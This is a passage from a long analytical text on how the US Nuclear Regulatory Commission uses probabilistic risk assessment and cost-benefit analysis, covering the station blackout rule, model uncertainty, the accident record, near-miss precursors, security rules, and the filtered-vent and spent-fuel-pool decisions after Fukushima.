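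Assuming that every plant could last only 2 hours may also have overstated the rule's benefit. Rubin expected most plants to be able to meet a 4-hour requirement without major new equipment. If a plant's batteries and water could already last 4 hours, and its operators already knew what to do, the rule added little protection but would still have received credit for going from 2 hours to 4. In the first example above, that credit was 21 per million reactor-years. Some operators probably did have procedures, because the NRC had asked for them in 1981.

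The decline in grid losses also lowers the credit. By a rough calculation, if CDF without the rule had fallen in proportion to all grid losses, and the rule had still removed the same 62 percent of it, the credit would be about 11 per million reactor-years instead of 26. If CDF had fallen in proportion to weather losses alone, the credit would be about 19. Both figures are probably too low, because the staff had already allowed for some decline in losses caused by faults at plants.

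By contrast, the additional power supplies raised costs. The staff had not expected owners to buy any, but they bought 19, for an estimated $174 million. The NRC based this figure on the cost of one generator at Davis-Besse, about $9 million. Owners had a commercial motive, since a spare supply let them do more maintenance without shutting the reactor down. The staff valued that benefit at about $50 million and subtracted it, which left a net cost of $187 million.

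The owner of Davis-Besse expected to save $5.25 million over the plant's remaining life. That would not have paid for the generator, so the owner probably would not have bought it without the rule.

With the supplies included, the rule cost about $1,050 per person-rem, just above the old $1,000 benchmark but within the range the staff had forecast. In 1997, the NRC had used a different method and estimated an average of $4,750. It considered that figure too high because a few plants had spent more than $10 million each and the method did not fully credit other economic benefits. The rule was probably good value at most plants, since about 70 percent of reactors had spent less than $1,000 per person-rem, but it was expensive at a few.

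### What the absence of accidents can confirm

Rubin estimated that over 25 years, the chance of a blackout damaging a core at any of 125 reactors was about 1 in 8 without the rule and 1 in 20 with it. It was therefore likely that no such accidents would occur, with or without the rule.

A later review can establish that owners installed equipment and trained operators and, with enough pooled data, whether generators fail less often. To attribute an improvement to the rule, the staff would need to compare these plants with similar ones that the rule did not cover, or at least find a trend that changed when the rule took effect. The rule applied to every plant, and the generator data show no such change. The staff can put better failure rates into a risk model and recalculate CDF, but the result will still depend on the model's assumptions about how failures combine.

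The NRC's rule on reactors that fail to shut down automatically, section 50.62, is harder still to check. The rule, adopted in 1984, requires backup equipment separate from the normal shutdown system. Raughley and Lanik (2003) reviewed it under the same NRC program in *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*. Plants lose grid power often enough for analysts to see how their generators respond, but a shutdown system almost never fails completely when a plant needs it. At Salem in 1983, the automatic system failed twice within a few days, and operators shut the reactor down by hand. With so few failures to study, analysts have to rely more on tests of individual parts and on assumptions about whether those parts could fail together.

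The NRC recommended that new rules include quantitative objectives so that staff can evaluate the rules later. The blackout rule had such an objective for CDF, which the staff could check only with another model. They could check the generator reliability targets against plant records, and in doing so they found the problem with maintenance.

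## Uncertainty, omissions and the accident record

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff who check one risk model against another learn little about errors both models share. NUREG-1855, the NRC's 2017 guide to uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment, divides what analysts don't know about a plant's risk into three kinds.

- Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the value of an input. An analyst may have records of only a few generator failures, so the true failure probability could be well above or below the estimate.
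- Model uncertainty arises when experts can represent part of a plant in several ways and have not agreed which is right. One example is the seals on a pressurized-water reactor's main coolant pumps, which may leak if they lose their own cooling.
- Completeness uncertainty comes from accident causes that the model leaves out. A plant's owner may, for instance, have no model of accidents that begin during a shutdown.

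All three are gaps in knowledge. They are separate from chance, which the model already expresses as frequencies and probabilities.

### Carrying uncertainty through the calculation

Analysts account for parameter uncertainty by giving each input a probability distribution instead of a single value. A computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates the core damage frequency (CDF), and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the CDF is, and NRC staff normally compare the mean with the applicable limit.

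Analysts have to link the draws when two inputs come from the same data. In the invented example of a plant with two generators and separate fuel tanks, each generator fails with probability 0.1, so both fail with probability 0.01. Suppose analysts think the true figure for this type of generator is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18. The average is still 0.1, but both generators have the same true figure. The probability that both fail is therefore the average of 0.02² and 0.18², or 0.0164, and the CDF rises from 40 to about 66 per million reactor-years. In general, if q is the uncertain failure probability, the mean of q² equals the square of the mean of q plus the variance of q, so an analyst who draws the two values separately will underestimate the risk.

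Model uncertainty is harder to treat this way. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps that each fail with probability 0.02, and engineers disagree about whether one pump delivers enough water. If one is enough, cooling fails with probability 0.0004. If the plant needs both, the probability is 0.0396, about a hundred times higher. More data on pump failures would not settle whether one pump is enough.

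Analysts usually choose one answer and then test how much the result changes under the other. They could instead give each answer a weight, as the NRC did in its 1990 study of five plants. If they were 90 percent confident that one pump is enough, the weighted probability would be about 0.0043. That figure is ten times too high if one pump is enough and nine times too low if it is not, and it depends on the 90 percent, which is an opinion. If a model has a published basis, has passed peer review and is in wide use, the NRC lets analysts adopt it as a "consensus model" and largely stop treating the question as uncertain. This makes analyses easier to compare, but experts can agree on a model that is wrong.

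How analysts handle completeness uncertainty depends on whether they know what the model is missing. If it leaves out earthquakes, they can model them or calculate a pessimistic upper limit for the risk. They can't do either for accident causes that nobody has recognized, so the NRC relies on safety margins and other protections outside the model to cover them. A published uncertainty range for core damage frequency therefore mostly reflects parameter uncertainty, and the true frequency can lie far outside it.

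### When errors cancel

Supporters of risk credit often argue that a model can be wrong about total risk and still correctly estimate how much a rule reduces it, because the same errors appear in the base case and the adjusted case. The table tests this argument with the earlier example of better backup power and faster recovery. In every row, the model gives a CDF of 40 per million reactor-years without the rule and 10 with it, a reduction of 30, or 75 percent. The true values in the table are invented.

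| What the model gets wrong | True CDF without the rule | True CDF with the rule | True reduction | True share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| The plant loses grid power twice as often as the model assumes | 80 | 20 | 60 | 75% |
| The model omits earthquakes, which the rule does not affect | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| The model omits floods, whose contribution the rule halves | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
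| The model omits a kind of fire that the rule makes three times as frequent | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% |

An error in the rate of grid losses multiplies the base-case CDF (B) and the adjusted CDF (A) by the same factor (m). This factor cancels from the ratio, because mA/mB = A/B, but it scales the difference, because mB − mA = m(B − A). The screening chart and the dollar benefit both use the difference, so the rule here should get twice the credit the model calculates. A shared factor doesn't change the ranking of two rules that act on the same accidents, because it multiplies both credits by the same factor.

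Omitting earthquakes has the opposite effect. The reduction of 30 is still correct, but the rule removes a much smaller share of the plant's risk than the model indicates. The defense works for cost-benefit analysis in this case.

Errors don't cancel for the floods and the fire because the rule changes the frequency of accidents that the model leaves out. The credit is too low for a rule that also helps against floods and three times too high for one that makes fires more frequent. An omission is harmless only if the rule doesn't affect the missing accidents, which is hard to establish for accidents nobody has studied. Analysts also can't count on errors canceling if the two cases come from different models, as they did in the NRC's review of the station blackout rule.

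### People, organizations and linked hazards

Risk models represent operators mainly by the probability that they fail to act in time. Analysts often assume the timing that leaves operators the least time to act, which tends to overstate the risk. But at Three Mile Island, the operators made the accident worse by acting. They cut the flow of emergency cooling water because they wrongly believed the reactor's cooling system was too full. An analyst can list the steps in a procedure much more easily than everything a confused operator might do.

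Operators can also save a plant in ways that no model credits. In 1975 a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama burned the cables that controlled much of one reactor's emergency cooling. The operators used pumps that normally served other purposes to keep the core covered with water.

A badly run organization can make many failures more likely at once. In the two-generator example, if poor management doubled each generator's chance of failing and the chance that operators don't restore power in time, the three doublings would raise the CDF eightfold. The NRC notes that PRAs typically leave out both organizational factors and ageing, partly because experts don't agree on how to include them. To credit a rule on management, an analyst has to estimate how much it lowers failure rates, usually by judgment.

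Natural hazards can also defeat several protections at once. The NRC's guide lists more than 40 hazards for analysts to consider, including tsunamis, fog and solar storms, but mostly treats them as separate entries. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off grid power and caused the tsunami that flooded the generators. Damage at each reactor then slowed work at its neighbors, but many PRAs cover only one reactor at a time. In December 1999, a storm at Blayais in France brought down power lines and drove water over the plant's dike into rooms that held safety pumps.

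Treating such events as independent can greatly understate how often they happen together. Suppose a plant floods once in 100 years and loses grid power once in 25 years. If the two were unrelated, both would happen in the same week about 8 times in a million years. If half of all floods come with a storm that also cuts grid power, they happen together once in 200 years, about 650 times as often.

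### Security rules without an attack frequency

The guide does not list deliberate attack among its hazards. Analysts have no useful record of serious attacks on American reactors to estimate a frequency from, and a past rate might not last. Attackers can study a plant's defenses, look for the weakest point or choose another target, so a security rule may change how often attacks happen as well as how often they succeed.

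The NRC therefore starts by assuming an attack. Its "design basis threat" is the most severe attack that a plant's security force must be able to repel (Congressional Research Service, 2010). In 2005 Congress gave the NRC criteria to consider in revising that threat, and the 2007 revision assumed that attackers could work in several teams and enter from several points. In force-on-force exercises, mock attackers test whether the guards can stop them. These exercises provide evidence about how likely an attack of the assumed kind is to succeed, but not about how often anyone would attempt one.

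Under the adequate-protection exception, the NRC can require a security measure without showing that it reduces risk. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC imposed new security requirements on plants by order. In a later final rule, *Power Reactor Security Requirements*, it wrote similar requirements into its general regulations and added several new ones. In its regulatory analysis of power reactor security, the NRC considered two options, doing nothing and amending the regulations.

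When the staff do compare costs and benefits, they often describe the security benefit only in words. For one proposed rule, the NRC estimated its own costs at $2.14 million over 20 years, at a 7 percent discount rate, but concluded that it could evaluate the benefits, including security, only qualitatively. Data on consequences can also be missing. The main rule on protecting reactors from sabotage does not require owners to analyze the consequences of a successful attack, according to the NRC's technical basis for changing the rule for small and non-water-cooled reactors.

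A risk model can still help with part of the problem, because its minimal cut sets show what an attacker would have to disable and what guards should protect. Campbell notes that PRA is central to security planning under the new Part 53 licensing framework.

A break-even analysis can show how frequent attacks would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. Suppose a measure costs $1 million a year at one plant and lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from 30 to 10 percent. If a successful attack would do $14.3 billion of harm, the same as an average accident in the earlier example, the measure prevents $2.86 billion of expected harm per attack. It is worth its cost if attackers would strike that plant more than once in about 2,900 years, or a fleet of 100 such plants more than once in about 29 years. Officials can debate whether attacks that frequent are plausible, but the calculation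 leaves out attackers who would move to another target.

The same gap makes it hard to judge a relaxation of security rules. In June, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a rule, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), that it says would reduce the regulatory burden while still providing reasonable assurance of safety and security. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the proposal would let owners dramatically weaken their protection. Without an attack frequency, neither side can calculate how much the total risk would change. In January, the NRC reversed a separate plan to end its aircraft impact requirements, according to Nuclear News' *NRC updates* (2026). Those requirements make designers of new reactors assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant.

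### The Lewis committee

The first major outside review of reactor PRA reached similar conclusions about uncertainty in 1978. The NRC had asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The Lewis committee considered event trees and fault trees an advance and wanted the NRC to use them more widely. But it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it judged their error bounds "greatly understated".

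The committee criticized the study's sparse data, questionable statistical methods and arbitrary way of estimating common-cause failures. It found some errors that understated risk and others that overstated it, such as giving operators too little credit for improvising during an accident. It also had trouble following some calculations from beginning to end. It said the executive summary described the study poorly and made it easy for readers to treat the results as proof that reactors were acceptably safe.

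In January 1979 the Commission accepted the findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable. The staff could still use the study's methods where the data were good enough.

The accident at Three Mile Island followed in March. A valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped while the operators misread the situation. The Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on. The accident therefore supported using PRA to find weaknesses, but it gave no reason to trust the study's estimate of overall accident frequency. A risk credit requires roughly correct frequencies, which were the part of PRA the committee trusted least.

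### What 4,000 reactor-years can test

Operating experience provides a check that does not depend on a risk model. Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026), a law firm article, puts total operating experience at almost 4,000 reactor-years by the end of 2025. Large American power reactors have had one core damage accident in that time, at Three Mile Island. Part of the fuel also melted in 1966 at Fermi 1, a small experimental breeder reactor near Detroit.

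At the NRC's mean CDF of about 5 in 100,000, 4,000 reactor-years would produce an average of 0.2 accidents. The table shows the probability of different numbers of accidents at that frequency and three others.

| True CDF per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of none | Chance of exactly one | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in a million | 0.02 | 98% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 5 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 16% | 2% |
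| 25 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 50 in 100,000 | 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |

One accident in 4,000 reactor-years is a frequency of 25 per 100,000, five times the model estimate. But exactly one accident in that period is only a little more than twice as likely at the higher frequency as at the model's. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from about one accident in 78,000 reactor-years to one in 840, which includes the model estimate. The record is therefore only weak evidence that accidents are more frequent than the models estimate.

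The comparison is also biased against the models, because they describe plants after decades of improvements, while Three Mile Island happened when American reactors had accumulated only several hundred reactor-years. The roughly 3,500 accident-free reactor-years since then are too few to confirm the model estimate. With 95 percent confidence, they rule out only frequencies above about one accident per 1,200 reactor-years, 17 times the model estimate. To rule out a frequency twice the model estimate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have to run for 300 years without an accident.

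The NRC's own risk estimates have changed by more than the accident record alone could support. In 1985 it told Congress that the chance of a severe core damage accident at an American reactor within 20 years was about 45 percent. That estimate assumed 100 reactors and a core damage frequency of 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, six times the later mean. No such accident happened, but there was a 55 percent chance of that even if the 1985 estimate was right.

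The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, which would produce one accident on average at a rate of 5 per 100,000 reactor-years. Three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, damaged five cores. At that rate, the chance of at least three accidents is about 8 percent and the chance of at least five is about 0.4 percent, so the strength of the evidence against the rate depends heavily on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. Counting it as one is better for a statistical test that assumes independent events, because a single tsunami disabled all three reactors.

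### Published estimates and the replies

In *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents*, Jos Lelieveld and colleagues (2012) counted four meltdowns, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in 14,500 reactor-years. That is about one per 3,600 reactor-years, which they rounded to one per 5,000. Counting Fukushima as a single event would give one per 7,250.

The physicist Suvrat Raju argued in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) that the record rules out the industry's risk estimates with very high confidence. His argument is strong against a claim of one accident per million reactor-years, because at that rate the chance of three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be about one in a million. The argument is much weaker against a claim of 5 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. The lowest estimates are also mostly for new designs, which have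 run for few reactor-years.

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette (2017) used a larger set of events and measured severity partly by cost. They found that costly events had become less frequent since the 1970s, but the worst ones accounted for most of the total cost. Their models gave a 50 percent chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Including smaller events gave them more data, but they had to extrapolate from those events to the largest ones.

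Defenders of risk models reply that worldwide averages mix very different reactors. The Chernobyl reactor had a design that no American utility uses. Without that accident, the rest of the record fits a frequency of 5 in 100,000 reasonably well. Defenders also point out that owners and regulators made changes after each accident. Wheatley and his colleagues acknowledged that they could not yet measure the effect of the changes made after Fukushima.

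These are good objections to using the world average for an American plant today, but they do not show that the models are right. Improvements after an accident mainly address the causes it revealed, and the next accident may have a cause that the regulator has not considered and the models omit.

### Learning from near misses

Precursors, events that complete part of a path to an accident, happen much more often than accidents. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979, after the Lewis committee recommended making more use of operating experience.

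Plant owners report failures and other unusual events to the NRC. Its staff enter what happened into a risk model of the plant, for instance by setting the failure probability of a broken generator to 1. They keep the usual failure probabilities for the other equipment and calculate the chance that the event would have led to core damage. If the plant ran for a time with a hidden fault, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over that period. An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least 1 in 1,000.

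In the earlier example, a loss of grid power has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage (0.01 × 0.1). If one of the two generators was out for maintenance at the time, the chance would be 1 in 100. A fleet of 100 such plants, each losing grid power once in 25 years, would have about four grid losses a year to study, but only one core damage accident in 250 years.

One of the most serious American accident precursors occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the cooling water. The NRC estimated that this and other faults at the plant had raised the chance of core damage by about 6 in 1,000 over a year. The owner had put off inspecting and cleaning the lid, the kind of organizational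 failure that PRAs typically omit.

The part of a precursor that actually happened is strong evidence, but a risk model supplies the rest of the path to an accident, so the result can be wrong for the same reasons as any other PRA result. The program's first report, published in 1982, covered events from 1969 to 1979 and estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, replied that this was many times too high. Both estimates started from the same events, so they differed largely in how likely they took the remaining protections to be to fail.

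Precursors are more useful for checking parts of a model. If a plant's model predicts one loss of grid power in 25 years and the plant has three in five years, the staff know which input to question. If an event fits no path in the model, they also learn of an omission before it leads to an accident.

### Who checks the models

The professional standard for reactor PRAs requires peer review and requires analysts to identify their uncertainties, but it did not explain how to treat them. In April 2003 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's group of outside experts, recommended guidance on uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, and the Commission agreed. The NRC first issued that guidance, NUREG-1855, in 2009.

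Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reduce the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires. By April 2026 the committee was already concentrating on those functions, according to NRC minutes. On November 17, the NRC published a rule that limits the committee to reviews the NRC considers legally required and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by December 17, 2026.

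The rule ends the committee's triennial review of the NRC's safety research. It also removes the committee's authority to recommend a new rule and receive a response within 90 days. The Commission will no longer have to send the committee applications to renew reactor licenses. The notice excludes threat assessment, physical security, force-on-force exercises and offsite emergency response from the committee's reviews. The committee will therefore not routinely scrutinize security, where the NRC has no estimate of attack frequency and relies most on judgment.

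The NRC expects the rule to save about $390,000 a year at a 7 percent discount rate. None of that saving comes from the seven-member minimum, since the committee has recently had nine members. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the rule and says it reflects the committee's mission of advising on the safety of advanced reactors. It is reasonable to focus a small group on new designs, because they have the least operating experience. But the committee's 2003 letter and its 1991 complaint about inconsistent use of PRA were about how the NRC used risk models in general, and it is not clear that the new rule would leave room for similar letters. The Commission can still ask for a particular review, but it would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

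## Filtered vents and spent fuel: rules whose estimated benefit fell short

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, NRC staff analyzed two expensive measures that many experts wanted. One would put filters on the containment vents of older boiling-water reactors, and the other would move spent fuel out of storage pools sooner. Both had calculated benefits far below their costs. The staff recommended the filters anyway, but advised against requiring owners to move the fuel.

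### Venting a damaged reactor

The three reactors that melted at Fukushima had Mark I containments, an early design that is small for the amount of steam and hydrogen a melting core produces. The reactor sits in a chamber called the drywell, which connects to another, the wetwell, that is partly filled with water. If the pressure rises too far, operators can open a vent to keep the containment from bursting. Venting from the wetwell releases less radioactive material than venting straight from the drywell, because the gas first bubbles through the water, which traps much of the material.

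In March 2012 the NRC ordered the owners of 31 US reactors with Mark I or similar Mark II containments to install reliable vents. The order did not require the vents to work after the core had melted, when the gas is far more radioactive. In November, in a paper called SECY-12-0157, the staff gave the Commission four options:

- leave the order as it was
- require vents that would work in a severe accident, at about $2 million per reactor
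- require vents that also had filters, at about $15 million per reactor
- develop a performance standard that owners could meet with some combination of water sprays, pools and filters.

None of these would lower core damage frequency (CDF), so the staff could not use the screening chart. A committee of senior managers decided that the staff should estimate costs and benefits anyway. The staff did not claim that the vents were necessary for adequate protection, a claim that would have made cost irrelevant. The NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, an enclosure to the 2012 paper, cautioned against making that claim just because a proposal has failed a cost-benefit test.

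### How the staff modeled the vents

The staff built an event tree that started at core damage, with a frequency of 2 in 100,000 per reactor-year. They attributed 80 percent of that frequency to external hazards such as earthquakes. The tree branched on whether the vent opened, whether grid power returned, and whether workers could pump water into the drywell. Without water, molten fuel can melt through the drywell's steel liner.

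The NRC staff simulated accidents at a plant like Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and the results are in the NRC's appendix on severe accidents. In the staff's analysis, a vent that operators had to open by hand failed 30 percent of the time, as did the portable pump. A vent that opened automatically failed once in 1,000 times. In 5 percent of accidents, the release bypassed the containment, so the vent made little difference. The table shows the simulation results for a vent from the wetwell.

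| After core damage | Person-rem within 50 miles | Offsite cost |
|---|---|---|
| No vent, no water | 514,000 | $1.9 billion |
| Vent without filter, no water | 397,000 | $1.7 billion |
| Vent without filter, water added | 235,000 | $480 million |
| Vent with filter, no water | 183,000 | $270 million |
| Vent with filter, water added | 37,300 | $18 million |

These figures and the branch probabilities give the average dose per accident. With an automatic filtered vent, it is about:

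0.95 × (0.7 × 37,300 + 0.3 × 183,000) + 0.05 × 514,000 = 103,000 person-rem

Multiplying by the CDF gives about 2 person-rem per reactor-year. Without a vent, the figure is about 10, because almost every accident in the model had the result in the table's top row. Workers could rarely get water into the drywell unless the vent had opened. Much of the vent's credit therefore came from letting workers reach the places where they could connect a pump.

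| Automatic vent | Person-rem per reactor-year | Offsite cost per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | $37,900 |
| Wetwell, no filter | 5.9 | $18,100 |
| Wetwell, filter | 2.0 | $3,700 |
| Drywell, no filter | 73.5 | $630,000 |
| Drywell, filter | 2.6 | $4,600 |

An unfiltered vent from the drywell would have increased the expected dose sevenfold. The more reliably it opened, the more harm it would have done, since the figure for a manual drywell vent was 54.5. A rule that required a reliable vent without specifying where it connected could have increased the risk to the public.

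### A filter worth a twelfth of its cost

The staff valued these reductions over 25 years of remaining plant life at a 3 percent discount rate. They used the $2,000 per person-rem that applied at the time, and also tested $4,000 because the NRC was revising the figure. They also tested a core damage frequency ten times higher.

| Per reactor | Vent without filter | Vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
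| Public health | $150,000 | $290,000 |
| Workers' health | $11,000 | $19,000 |
| Offsite property | $348,000 | $600,000 |
| Onsite property | $268,000 | $430,000 |
| Total benefit | $0.78 million | $1.34 million |
| Total cost | $2.03 million | $16.13 million |
| Net benefit at $2,000 per person-rem | −$1.25 million | −$14.8 million |
| Net benefit at $4,000 | −$1.1 million | −$14.5 million |
| Net benefit at $2,000, CDF ten times higher | $5.7 million | −$2.7 million |
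| Net benefit at $4,000, CDF ten times higher | $7.4 million | $0.35 million |

Doubling the value of a person-rem barely changed the result, because public health made up about a fifth of the benefit. The filtered vent passed only when the staff also multiplied the core damage frequency by ten. That multiplier was high compared with the staff's separate uncertainty analysis, in which the 95th percentile of the risk reduction was about four times the best estimate.

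Even that pass is misleading, because most of the benefit came from the vent. Adding a filter to the vent brought $0.56 million of extra benefit for $14.1 million of extra cost, a ratio of 1 to 25. In the most favorable case, the extra benefit was $7.1 million, still only about half the extra cost.

### The staff's recommendation and the vote

The staff then rated each option on eleven qualitative factors, giving up to three arrows for each factor. The filtered vent got three arrows each for defense in depth, uncertainties, independence of barriers, emergency planning and international practices. It got two each for severe accident management, hydrogen control, external events and accidents at several reactors at once. Leaving the order unchanged got arrows for only two factors, consistency between reactor types and the NRC's policy on severe accidents.

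The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents* quotes a passage giving the staff's position that the quantifiable benefits of filters would not by themselves exceed the costs, but that the importance of containment justified requiring them. The staff recommended an order, while the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards preferred the performance standard. Pilgrim Watch, a Massachusetts group that wanted filters, called the standard a "do nothing now" approach.

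In March 2013 the Commission ordered vents that would work in a severe accident and told the staff to study filtering through a longer rulemaking. According to Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes nuclear power, the vote against ordering filters was 4 to 1, with only the chairman, Allison Macfarlane, supporting the staff's recommendation. Three of the four in the majority favored pursuing a filtering strategy by rulemaking. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *Nuclear Regulator Majority Vote Disregards Agency Staff Safety Recommendation* (2013) called the decision a "flat out denial of public safety" to save the industry money.

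However, the vents the Commission ordered had also failed the cost-benefit test under the staff's best estimates, with benefits of about 38 percent of their cost. The Commission also told the staff to ask for detailed guidance on qualitative factors. Revision 5 of the guidelines now includes an appendix on these factors, and the NRC directs analysts to consult the appendix and the Commission's instructions before presenting ratings as arrows.

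### The 2015 analysis

The staff analyzed filters again in June 2015, using a more detailed model and 20 combinations of vents, water and filters. The Commission had told them to assume the new vents were already in place, so they could credit a filter only for what it added. The staff estimated that long blackouts would damage the core about 9 times per million reactor-years, down from 16 in the 2012 analysis.

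The staff compared the cancer risk to an average person within 10 miles with the NRC's safety objective of 2 in a million per year, without completing a full cost-benefit analysis. To estimate the risk, they combined the worst values for any of the plants: a long blackout 7 times per 100,000 reactor-years, and a 2 in 1,000 chance of fatal cancer for each person if the core melted. They also assumed portable emergency equipment would fail 40 percent of the time. The resulting risk was about 7 in 100 million per year, almost 30 times below the objective. The staff concluded that no filter could bring a substantial increase in safety.

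The test changed more than the estimated risk did. In the 2015 model, adding water and a small filter lowered the expected dose from 13 to 4.5 person-rem a year and offsite cost from $99,000 to $29,000 a year. The dose reduction was slightly larger than the staff had calculated in 2012, and the cost reduction was twice as large. Yet at today's $5,200 per person-rem, over 25 years at a 3 percent discount rate, these reductions are worth only about $2 million per reactor. At the 2012 price of about $15 million, filters would have failed a cost-benefit test too.

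Filters mostly prevent displacement and economic damage, which the cancer objective also measures poorly. For the largest Mark I release in the 2015 study, the staff estimated that 467,000 people within 50 miles would be displaced, at an offsite cost of $47 billion. But because people would leave contaminated areas, the average person within 10 miles would have only about a 1 in 1,900 chance of fatal cancer. A plant could have such an accident every 270 years and still meet the cancer objective. The separate benchmark for core damage frequency, 1 in 10,000 a year, would rule that out, but filters get no credit under it because they don't make core damage less likely.

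The staff still wanted a rule that would make the vent order permanent and require owners to be able to add water. They had found that adding water prevented harm in a wider range of accidents than filters did, including some in which the release bypassed the filter. The Commission rejected the proposal. The chairman thought the rule would make no practical difference to safety, because the 2013 order was already binding and nobody expected to license another reactor of these types.

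### Should defense in depth outweigh the numbers?

Supporters of the filters started from defense in depth, the principle that a plant should have several independent protections, so its containment should work even if everything meant to prevent a meltdown has failed. The Mark I containment did badly by that standard. In the 2012 model, it failed in nearly every core damage accident unless a vent opened. But defense in depth doesn't specify how much protection is enough. The NRC has considered balancing measures that prevent accidents against measures that limit their harm, but it never formally adopted criteria for doing so.

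A stronger argument for the filter is that risk models leave out some causes of core damage. A filter can help whatever caused the core to melt, so a regulator can see its value without a complete list of causes. But for the filter's extra benefit to equal its extra cost, the true CDF would have to be about 25 times the estimate, or 5 in 10,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the 31 reactors would together average one core damage accident about every 65 years. They have not run long enough to rule that rate out, but the possibility that the models omit some causes doesn't make it likely.

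Filters also depend on other protections more than the principle suggests. The dose with a filter was five times higher when nobody could add water than when someone could, because molten fuel could open another path out of the containment. This favors spending first on vents and pumps, as the Commission did.

Supporters could reply that the dollar figures leave out much of the harm, such as broken communities and the shutdown of other reactors. Under the 2012 estimates, the filter would be worth its extra cost if it averted another $38 billion of this unpriced harm per core damage accident. That is a large sum, but someone might defend it by pointing to Japan's long shutdown of its reactors after Fukushima. The staff used arrows instead, so the commissioners had no such number to debate.

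The last step in the argument is that the law allows qualitative factors to decide the matter, and the Commission's definition of a substantial increase in safety does leave room for them. But the arrows used to rate these factors had no common scale, and some factors overlapped with each other or with the calculation. Defense in depth and independence of barriers are largely the same thing, and external events already accounted for 80 percent of the modeled core damage frequency. If such a list could justify any shortfall, the cost-benefit test would never stop a rule. It was reasonable to let these factors justify a vent whose estimated benefit fell $1.25 million short of its cost, and to ask for better evidence before adding a filter that increased the shortfall by $13.5 million.

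### Moving spent fuel out of pools

Reactor owners keep used fuel under water for years before they move it to dry casks, and most pools are densely packed. If a pool drains, the newest fuel can overheat, and its cladding can burn and release radioactive cesium. When owners move fuel to casks after it has cooled for at least five years, the pool holds less cesium and has more water around the hot fuel.

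In 2013 the staff studied what an extreme earthquake would do to the spent fuel pool at a Mark I plant in Pennsylvania. They chose an earthquake that would occur about once in 60,000 years, with stronger shaking than could reasonably be expected at the site. In their simulations, fuel overheated enough to cause a release only in the first 60 days after the reactor shut down for refueling, about 8 percent of the operating cycle. An earthquake of that size would fall in this period about once in 720,000 years. A release would also require the pool to leak and, in most cases, the emergency water supply to fail. Counting all causes, the staff estimated 0.7 to 5 releases per million reactor-years.

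In the worst accident, a small leak 25 to 60 days after shutdown with no emergency water added, a densely packed spent fuel pool released about 240 times as much cesium-137 as one holding less fuel. Hydrogen burned only in the densely packed pool.

The low frequency still made the expected benefit small. Over the plant's remaining 22 years, thinning the pool would avert an estimated 124 person-rem and $723,000 in offsite costs within 50 miles. At $2,000 per person-rem, the total benefit is less than $1 million. Estimates of the averted dose ranged from 60 to 1,260 person-rem, depending mostly on how clean land had to be before people could return. Under the strictest standard, thinning the pool would avert less dose but more economic loss than in the best estimate, because more people would stay away.

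The staff then counted harm beyond 50 miles and valued a person-rem at $4,000. Thinning the pool still cost more than it saved in eight of nine cases. The exception, which used the loosest standard for returning home and no discounting, had a net benefit of $27.1 million. Discounting turned that benefit into a net cost of $10.6 million at a 3 percent rate and $25.1 million at 7 percent.

In COMSECY-13-0030, issued in November 2013, the staff extended the analysis to pools across the country and recommended no further work on requiring faster transfers. The Commission agreed in 2014. The benefits exceeded the costs in some cases that combined high values for several inputs, but the staff argued that the safety gain would still be limited relative to the safety goals. For the Pennsylvania pool, even the highest release frequency gave an individual cancer risk of 2 in a billion per year, a thousandth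 of the objective. As with the filters, this measure leaves out most of the harm from losing land.

### The critics of the pool analysis

The physicists Frank von Hippel and Michael Schoeppner objected to the decision in *Reducing the Danger from Fires in Spent Fuel Pools* (2016), arguing that the NRC had undervalued thinning the pools by leaving out terrorism and harm beyond 50 miles. In a 2017 article in *Science* with Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, they also criticized the NRC for assuming that contaminated land could be cleaned up within a year. They estimated that thinning a pool would cost roughly $50 million.

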